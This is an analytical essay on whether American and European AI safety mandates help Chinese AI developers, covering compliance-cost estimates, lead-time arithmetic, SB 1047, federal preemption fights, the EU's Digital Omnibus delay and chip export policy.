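# Do American and European AI safety mandates hand ground to Chinese developers?

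## What losing ground to Chinese developers could mean

To prevent severe harm, an AI safety mandate legally requires companies that build artificial intelligence to test their systems, disclose how they manage the systems' dangers, secure them against theft or report accidents. (A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop.) American states and the European Union have passed some mandates, and legislators are debating many more. A common objection in those debates is that Chinese companies do not have the same duties, so the money and time that Western companies spend on compliance help Chinese rivals catch up.

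The objection has support at the top of the American government. In September 2026 President Donald Trump played down the need for new rules, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The same weekend Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted "some guardrails", provided that the country kept its edge over China. Two months later the opposition Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, already has many safety bills to consider.

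### The companies

Frontier developers train models at or near the highest current capability, and the United States has few of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts seven notable American model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) but considers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be competing at the frontier.

The Chinese field is wider, and its developers have more unusual origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is strongest in video. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a large model in June 2026 that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained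 parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American models are mostly closed, so customers pay to use them but can't download them.

American models led Chinese ones at the end of November. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American models also led that month on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* reports scores of about 74 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 72 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 61 for Kimi and 59 for DeepSeek's entry.

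### Why a domestic rule stops helping at the border

Safety work uses money and staff that a company could otherwise put into a better model. A company that does this work alone gives its rivals an advantage, so even a company that wants to be careful has a reason to skip it. A law can remove that reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in September, calling for regulation of all American frontier companies because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (The Straits Times, *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*).

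But "all American frontier companies" leaves out Moonshot and DeepSeek. An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Domestic firms A and B and foreign firm C each have a budget of 100. Each unit spent on development adds one unit of capability, and proper safety work costs 10.

| | Firm A (domestic) | Firm B (domestic) | Firm C (foreign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the safety work | 100 | 100 | 100 |
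| Only A does it | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| A law makes A and B do it | 90 | 90 | 100 |

If A does the safety work alone, it trails both rivals. A and B can both foresee this, so without a law both skip the work, even if both would prefer that everybody did it. The law moves A and B down together, so neither falls behind the other by being careful. Both now trail C by 10, though, and a customer who wants the most capable model and doesn't mind where it comes from will buy from C.

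I think this logic is sound, but it has less force when a law applies based on where a model is sold rather than where it is developed. The European Union's AI Act works this way, so a Chinese developer that sells in Europe has the same duties there as an American one. That developer then keeps its advantage only in other markets and in its own government's use of the model.

### Four things a country could lose

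Trump describes AI as a contest with a winner, a loser and no "second place", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). This assumes a single race, whereas *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the industry into three layers. The bottom layer is compute, the processing power that comes from advanced chips in data centers. Developers use compute to train models, and other businesses and institutions build applications on those models, such as a hospital's record system or a factory's robots. According to the essay, the United States is far ahead in compute and therefore ahead in models, but it is most vulnerable in applications, where China can draw on its strength in manufacturing.

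A country can lose ground in at least four ways across these layers. The most familiar is a shorter capability lead, meaning that another country's models match its best ones sooner. Recent estimates of the American lead run from three to nine months. The essay equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of lead. If lead grows with the logarithm of compute, a firm that gives up 10% of its compute, like A and B in the example, loses only about two to five weeks. A rule that makes a firm wait three months, by contrast, can take three months off the lead.

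Chinese developers can gain a larger share of the world market for models without taking the lead in capability, because buyers also care about price. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) cites a test in which one complex job cost $0.03 on DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 on Claude Fable 5. The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability* reports data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. Chinese models' share of the tokens (the units of text that models process) used by American companies there rose from about 11% at the start of 2026 to nearly half by the summer. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and a share of tokens is not a share of revenue. The same article quotes Chinese prices as low as $0.18 per million tokens, against an American average of $4. If half of all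 tokens sold at each of those prices, the Chinese half would bring in about 4% of the revenue.

Losing ground could also mean putting AI to use more slowly. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American strategy as a bet on frontier capability and the Chinese one as a bet on wide deployment, including in physical machines. China already installs more industrial robots than the United States, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in an article on Stanford University's AI Index. By the logic of the Chinese strategy, a country with slightly worse models could still get ahead by using them in more factories and schools.

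The last possible loss is influence over standards, meaning the technical formats, test methods and data rules that other countries follow. This is the hardest of the four losses to measure. JPMorganChase links it to market share, reasoning that whoever supplies a developing country's AI infrastructure also shapes its rules.

One rule can hurt the United States on some of these and help it on others. Suppose a law gives a federal agency 60 days to test each frontier model before its developer may sell it, and suppose the American lead is six months. The lead in publicly available models falls to four months. The lead inside the laboratories may hardly change, because the developer can use the unreleased model for its own research while it waits. Buyers who chose DeepSeek for its price have no new reason to switch. Hospitals and banks get each model two months later, but they may trust it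 more. *Regulate or Compete?*, an older essay from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argues that companies and the public hold back from AI until they believe it is safe and accurate. If other governments come to rely on the agency's tests, the United States gains influence over standards.

Concerns about slow AI adoption apply more to rules for users than to rules for a handful of frontier developers. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Colorado's AI Act of 2024 as requiring institutions that use AI in decisions about people to assess it for discrimination every year. Such a duty adds little to Anthropic's or OpenAI's training costs, but it could deter a small business from using AI at all.

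### Four kinds of mandate

Mandates also differ in what they require of developers. The lightest only require disclosure and reporting, such as publishing a safety policy or telling the government when something goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House, would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Complying takes mostly staff time, and the effect on competition depends on whether the published material contains anything a Chinese rival could use. Some disclosure duties may even protect the lead, because a developer that has to explain how it guards its model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, has a reason to guard them better against spies.

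Testing and audits cost more because they require specialists, compute and access for outsiders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independent audits and continuing safety assessments among the duties in the FRONTIER Act, a bill with sponsors in both parties. The effect of such duties depends on whether the tests run alongside development or delay it, and on who pays. Much of the cost of an audit is the same for large and small companies, so a badly drafted rule could reduce the number of American developers while China keeps its dozens. Legislators can limit that effect with thresholds. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and would cover an operator that offers such a system to others only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

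When a mandate requires approval before release, a finished model can't reach customers until the government decides. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that comes close to this, the FRONTIER Act. The draft is closer to a system in which release goes ahead unless an official blocks it than to one in which every model waits for approval. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and the order could extend to the developer's internal use. The main question for this kind of mandate is how long the delay would be compared with the lead over Chinese developers.

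Limits on training are the most far-reaching mandates. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The lost time would matter far more than the expense. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, each month of pause could shorten the American lead by up to a month, so the effect on that lead depends almost entirely on whether China pauses too. The claim that "safety regulation helps China" therefore covers both bills that would cost developers a few salaries and bills that would halt their work, and evidence about one kind is of little use in judging the other.

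### The facts that decide the matter

In the three-firm example, C had an advantage of 10, but that figure depends on several assumptions, each of which corresponds to a factual question about the real industry.

One is the cost of the mandates. The example attributed the full cost of 10 to the law. If A and B would have spent 7 on safety anyway, to reassure customers or avoid lawsuits, the law adds only 3, which is the compliance overhead.

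The example also left out the rules Chinese developers face, including a duty to register public AI services with the government before launch. If those rules reduce C's figure by 6, to 94, its advantage over A and B shrinks to 4.

The example started all three firms level, so it doesn't show how much a lead matters. If A and B have better chips, so that each unit they spend yields two units of capability, they reach 200 without the law and 180 with it, against C's 100. The law narrows their lead by a fifth, but they stay ahead. The narrowing could still matter to someone who thinks the last few months before some decisive capability are what count.

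Finally, the effect of a safety law depends on where Chinese progress comes from. In the example, C's capability came entirely from its own spending. Suppose instead that 60 units come from its own work and the rest from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Suppose also that distillation gives C 0.4 units for every unit the leading domestic firm has. When the law lowers A and B from 100 to 90, C falls from 100 to 96 and leads by 6 instead of 10. C may also depend on foreign chips. If export controls, the government limits on selling technology abroad, remove 30 units of its own work, C ends at 66 and trails both domestic firms by 24, with the safety law still in force.

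## The argument that safety mandates help China, and its use in lawmaking

Politicians and companies rarely set this argument out in full. They usually state one part and leave the audience to fill in the rest. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains military and economic power that lasts.
2. The American lead over China is short, so a modest delay could end it.
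3. Safety mandates slow the developers they bind, and they bind Western developers more tightly than Chinese ones.
4. China will not slow its own developers in return.

If all four hold, each mandate raises the chance that China ends up with lasting power over the United States and its allies.

The argument depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would last. If leadership can change hands every few years, a month's delay loses a country about a month of advantage, which it can win back. But if whoever is ahead at some decisive moment stays ahead for good, even a short delay could lose the lead permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American lead at that moment is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine months. A mandate that delays American developers by one month would then put China ahead in one case out of nine, and a two-week delay would do so in about one case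 out of twenty. Someone who thinks the result would be permanent might find even the smaller risk unacceptable.

The argument that safety mandates help China justifies voting against a mandate only if the mandate would prevent less harm than it risks. If a rule delayed developers by a month but also cut the chance of an accident as terrible as the outcome opponents fear from 30% to 10%, the same reasoning would favor the rule. Most speeches and letters that use the argument leave out this comparison.

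### The premises in their holders' words

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened a hearing in May 2025 by saying that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st century global order", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). After the hearing, he said that the winner would dominate the coming decades "both economically and militarily", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

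The Trump administration started from the same premise two months later. In a foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Asia Times quotes the plan's opening claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The plan then compares AI with the space race.

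Unlike the space race, AI development may not have a finish line. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called AI "a long-term, infinite race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). If he is right, a country that falls a month behind has time to recover. The Action Plan's claim is also about having the largest ecosystem, which is closer to market share than to having the most capable model. A safety test that delays one model by a month could barely change the ecosystem's size.

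When the White House asked for proposals for the plan, OpenAI argued that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence, although he rated it as at best on par with several American models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at the May hearing that the United States was ahead but that China was not far behind.

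Huang's estimates varied more. In late October 2025 he said that the United States was "well ahead today". About a week later he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", then said in a statement later that day that China was "nanoseconds behind". Axios connects his prediction of a Chinese win to his frustration with calls for regulation. He had complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidized energy for companies that ran Chinese chips.

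Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement about regulation slowing the industry at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quotes him saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI for censorship and surveillance, which The Daily Signal (2025) described as attacking Beijing without naming China. Vance made most of the argument, but he didn't say outright that rules would help those adversaries, as Cruz did. A memo on the May hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group (2025) links to Cruz's press release, whose web address includes the claim that adopting Europe's approach to regulation will cause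 China to win.

A state can apply a safety mandate to any developer that sells there, but Lehane wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He argued that China therefore benefits from "regulatory arbitrage", the advantage of facing looser rules than one's rivals. He has a point about open-weight models, because a state attorney general can fine OpenAI much more easily than a company in Hangzhou whose model Californians download for free.

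As evidence, Cruz told the hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He added that European companies get only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of the American share, and that a European Commission report attributes this to regulation. This is weak evidence about AI safety mandates. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, so it can't have caused a gap that opened over the previous three decades. Cruz himself also attributed the gap to two industries, technology and shale gas and oil, and AI rules don't affect shale. The funding figure is more relevant, but European startups also have less venture capital to draw on and a market with many languages.

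To show that China will not slow down, these speakers mostly cite its ambition. Cruz and Lehane both point to Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lehane adds that an authoritarian state can quickly gather energy, data and engineers, and that China can use its foreign infrastructure loans to spread DeepSeek's models. This suggests that the Chinese government wants to win, but it could want that and still regulate Chinese developers heavily. None of these statements covers the rules that Beijing already applies to its developers.

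### SB 1047 and the veto that didn't mention China

Technology companies used the argument before there were any AI safety bills. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes. If a senator asked about breaking up the company, he was to reply that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Facebook in 2020 and lost in 2025, because the judge found that the agency had not proved a current monopoly.

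The argument's first big test in AI was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. For models that cost over $100 million to train, it would have required developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among its opponents and predicted that it would damage American competitiveness, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Fortune (2024) reported in July that opponents also said the bill could let China take the lead.

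Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, argued in a letter to Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", so this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens". But the letter's seven listed objections are about startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague drafting, the shutdown duty and open models. The letter mentions China again in the part on California's economy, as one of the places the state might lose developers to. Its examples of companies that moved or expanded elsewhere are Apple, HP and Tesla, which went to states such as Texas and North Carolina.

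OpenAI used competition with China to argue first for federal regulation and then for a voluntary scheme. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 but supported federal regulation, arguing that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Seven months later, OpenAI's Lehane proposed a much looser arrangement, in which companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and in return get relief from state laws. He gave SB 1047 as an example of the kind of law to override.

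Fortune (2024) reported in August that Wiener answered the threat that companies would leave by saying the bill covered anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever they had their headquarters. On that reading, a Chinese developer with Californian customers would have had the same duties as Google. But Andreessen Horowitz claimed that nothing in the text required a developer to do business in California before the duties applied, and that the law could not constitutionally reach developers elsewhere. The disagreement matters to the China argument because a law that covers only developers in California gives foreign firms an advantage that a law covering everyone who serves Californians does not.

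Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his veto message never mentions China. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He also rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

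Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 may not give all his reasons. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had pressed him to veto the bill, as had much of California's largest industry. Still, he probably would not have signed SB 53 a year later if he had thought that every safety mandate on frontier AI would help China. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it drops the features of SB 1047 that companies most disliked.

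### Overriding state laws

After California, the debate moved to preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. At his hearing, Cruz had already praised the ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998. The trade group NetChoice welcomed the hearing and warned that overreaching rules give "an advantage to global competitors". House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and Cruz became its main champion in the Senate.

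On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The argument about China had strong political support, since Cruz, its leading advocate, chaired the relevant committee, his party controlled both chambers and the president agreed with him. But the moratorium would also have blocked state laws unrelated to frontier models, including protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort to remove it for those reasons, and Cruz voted with her. Because the moratorium covered so much else, we can't infer from the vote what senators think about safety mandates for OpenAI. The vote does suggest that rivalry with China was not enough to make them give up other things they cared about.

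Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order justifies these measures by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or use money to persuade the state.

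The industry also put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on frontier AI safety. It claimed that such laws would make it possible for China to win. New York's governor signed an amended version of the bill in December 2025.

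In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, praised the proposal for stressing the urgency of American leadership. But CCIA's most detailed case for preemption has little to do with international competition. The group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. That spring, CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

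Trump repeated his position in September 2026, after months of accidents involving AI agents, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company.

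The accord makes the objection to mandates harder to understand. An outside audit takes the same staff and time whether a company promised it or a statute requires it. If audits would let China win the race, Trump should have opposed the accord as well. One possible answer is that a company can drop a promise if China gets too close, whereas Congress is slow to repeal a law. That is a reasonable argument for writing an emergency exemption into a mandate. Another is that officials would draft the duty badly or enforce it clumsily, which may be true but is an objection to a particular bill rather than to mandates in general.

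### What changed after the November election

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. It covers only developers that train a model using more than 10^26 individual calculations. The original bill would have imposed new federal duties on these developers. In return, it would have exempted them from any "new substantive obligations" from the states on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so federal law would in practice have set the maximum requirements in those areas.

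On November 19, about two weeks after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

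A federal floor would leave developers with more compliance work than a ceiling, which would give them one set of rules to follow. Under a floor, they would have to meet the federal rules plus whatever the strictest large state adds, and few American companies can give up the California market. The industry would then have new federal duties without the relief from state laws that was supposed to come with them.

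The argument now has its greatest practical influence in the White House. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and an article in the National Law Review predicts that Trump's veto and the Senate filibuster will stop many bills before 2028. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Some of those Republicans may be persuadable, since the same article cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Supporters could also attach a mandate to a defense or spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

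### Europe's delay

European politicians have their own version of the argument, and China is not always the main rival in it. In an influential 2024 report on competitiveness for the European Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi worried about both China and the United States, but he mainly compared Europe with American productivity and American technology companies. European leaders soon took up the theme. At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised, "We have to cut red tape and we will". The headline of Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, includes her promise but seems to attribute it to Vance.

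The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws, in November 2025. The part on AI took effect in July 2026 and postpones the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules that matter most to a frontier developer are the duties on developers of general-purpose models. These had applied since August 2025, and the package did not postpone them.

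The delay would be a strange defense against Chinese developers, because a Chinese company that sells hiring software in the EU gets the same extra 16 months as a German one. It makes more sense as help for European businesses that use AI, and for the many companies and regulators that weren't ready. American opponents of regulation cite Europe as a warning. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had decided to keep some AI models out of the EU. Those decisions are evidence that regulation, or uncertainty about it, can delay AI products in a market, but they are little evidence of where the best models will come from.

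### Did the argument decide anything?

Fear of China does not seem to have decided these cases. The moratorium failed in a Republican Senate, where supporters of the China argument were strongest. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave the bill's opponents the result they wanted, but his reasons had nothing to do with China. Connecticut and New York passed their laws despite industry opposition. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause changed within weeks of an election, which suggests that the new majority caused the change, not a new estimate of how far China lags.

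Executive Order 14365 is the best example for the other side. Trump cited the AI race as his reason, and the order did what the argument's proponents recommend. But he had favored light regulation from the start of his term, so it's hard to know whether he was persuaded by the race or used it to explain a policy he already wanted.

Companies also used the China argument for purposes other than avoiding safety rules. In his submission, Lehane asked the government for relief from state AI laws and for protection of AI training on copyrighted material. He wrote that Chinese developers would use the material anyway, so strict copyright would handicap American laboratories and barely protect authors. Fortune (2025) noted how often the submission mentioned China and summarized its message as a warning that China would take the lead if OpenAI didn't get its way. Facebook had earlier used the argument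 against being broken up. The argument could be true despite the companies' self-interest, but because they also use it about antitrust and copyright, it tells us little about safety audits in particular.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing, agrees with him about the rivalry with China but disagrees that mandates weaken the American side. She told him that she was "all for winning" and warned of "another Huawei", the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment spread widely before Washington tried to remove it. She wanted the United States to move fast by setting standards that other countries would follow. She will probably chair the committee from January, and the National Law Review reports that her plans for AI include enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

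None of this proves that the argument has no influence. It may discourage legislators from introducing strict bills or persuade sponsors to weaken them, and neither effect would show up in votes or veto messages. Industry pressure narrowed SB 1047 before it reached Newsom, but the industry had many complaints, and there is no good way to separate the effect of the China argument from the rest.

### Fewer rules at home, more chips for China

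Critics can also accuse some people who make this argument of inconsistency. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reports that Vance promised in Paris to "close pathways" by which adversaries could obtain dangerous AI capabilities. Ten months later, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that these included Alibaba. None of the chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. But the decision is still hard to reconcile with the claim that America must avoid even a brief delay.

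*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years of lead. At that rate, chip sales that doubled Chinese developers' compute would shorten the American lead by roughly four to seven months, while a mandate that used up a tenth of an American developer's compute would shorten it by about two to five weeks. Someone who rejects the mandate because it shortens the lead should therefore be far more worried about chip sales.

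The charge doesn't apply to everyone who opposes mandates. OpenAI asked in its submission for relief from state laws, but it also wanted to keep China in a category of countries with no access to American AI systems. Just Security found that federal preemption and export controls were both common themes in the submissions for the Action Plan. At his hearing, Cruz attacked a Biden-era rule on chip exports, but his complaint was that it would stop allies and other foreign countries from buying American and so hand those markets to China. Speaker Mike Johnson now supports adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. All these positions fit with a belief that the American lead is short and valuable.

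Huang and the administration reply that if Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones, giving Chinese chipmakers the customers and experience they need to compete everywhere else. Reuters' *China Will Win AI Race Says Jensen Huang* (2025) summarizes the worry that a ban would keep China's huge developer base out of the American ecosystem and eventually make the United States lose its leadership. Huang has said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and he wants the United States to win 80% of the global AI market. He also estimates that the Chinese market is worth $50 billion to Nvidia, so the company would profit greatly from the policy he considers best for the United States.

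This reply makes the two positions consistent, but it changes what the race is about. The case against mandates relied on a lead in capability so short that a few weeks could be decisive. Supporters of chip sales are concerned with which country's technology the rest of the world builds on over many years, and they accept that Chinese models will improve sooner as a result of the sales. If that slower contest is what matters, a few weeks of safety testing at OpenAI can't do much harm, because testing a model doesn't stop anyone from buying Nvidia chips.

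Supporters of sales could argue that Chinese dependence on American chips protects the capability lead in the long run, since Washington could cut off the supply at a critical time. This argument holds only if Beijing lets its developers become dependent. Beijing seems to have no intention of doing so, since Huang himself complains that it subsidizes energy for companies that use Chinese chips.

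## The argument that mandates cost too little to matter

A safety mandate can make the United States lose its lead only if complying noticeably slows developers. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the slowdown. He concluded that it is so small that nobody can yet tell whether safety laws hurt the American position or help it. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, replied that he agreed with most of Alexander's points but disagreed with the conclusion.

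### From $25 million to a 9.8-fold advantage

Alexander was referring to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball. By his summary, the largest companies would have to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may and may not do, and they could not punish whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if they could.

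Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do similar work. He put those budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, then raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the lower figure. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He then allowed "maybe another 1%" for what he understood to be the safety movement's next requests: outside audits and chips that report their location.

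The last step is to convert the added cost into lost capability. If a company has a fixed budget and training costs 2% more, it can afford 1/1.02, or about 98%, as much training. Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. A developer that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best can now train one about 9.8 times bigger. At his rate of one to two years of lead per tenfold advantage, it loses a few days. Any starting advantage would shrink by the same proportion, so a twofold advantage would fall to 1.96.

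### How good are the inputs?

Nearly all of these numbers are guesses, as Alexander acknowledges. The nonprofits' budgets are his own estimates, he adopts the $25 million "for the sake of argument", and the tenfold multiplier comes from people he doesn't name. He says he doesn't know the details of the audits and chip checks. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought, without giving a figure, that location checks would cost far more than another 1%, because the industry would have to re-engineer how it sells chips and runs data centers.

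The training cost seems to have been Alexander's worst guess. He may have extrapolated it. A February 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten put GPT-4 at $100 million and GPT-5 at $2.5 billion, and another 25-fold increase would give $62.5 billion. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that the training run cost $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. This is a press estimate, not OpenAI's number, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 25 to reach even the bottom of Alexander's range.

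For a run costing $500 million to $1 billion, $25 million of testing adds 2.5% to 5%, and the insiders' multiplier would raise the total to between 25% and 50%. The tenfold advantage would then fall to between 6.7 and 8 times. By Alexander's own conversion rate, that would shorten the lead by one to four months, which is no longer trivial when estimates of the whole lead range from three to nine months.

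But the cost of the final training run is a poor measure of what a developer spends to improve its models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A year of safety testing competes for money with all of this work. TechSpot gives OpenAI's total research and development spending in 2025 as $19.18 billion. $25 million is 0.13% of that, and $250 million is 1.3%. So Alexander's 1% holds up quite well for OpenAI, even though he probably badly misjudged the cost of GPT-6.

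The argument is much weaker for a small developer. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese company Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing over a year. For an American company with that budget, the same $25 million would be 12% of the total. The argument therefore depends on the thresholds that confine these laws to the largest companies.

The 1% also includes some work that developers would do without a law. Krishnan says the major companies already spend "enormous sums" on evaluating and monitoring their models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of Astra that "so much of [its] compute goes into safety and alignment", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). He didn't say how much, and a lot of it may be unrelated to the tests a statute would require. Still, complying with a law should add less than the full cost of the testing.

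### Why Colorado worried Alexander more than California

Alexander doesn't think all AI regulation is cheap. The laws in his calculation bind a handful of companies that train models, and he compares the cost to a fixed charge on each training run for firms that can easily afford it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, would have required every school, hospital or business that used AI to make decisions about people to assess it for discrimination each year, tell those people about the AI, and let them appeal. Alexander feared that some institutions would never adopt AI, that startups would fail early, and that one company with good lawyers might take over a whole niche because customers felt legally safe with it. A percentage of training costs doesn't measure these losses, and having more chips doesn't make up for them.

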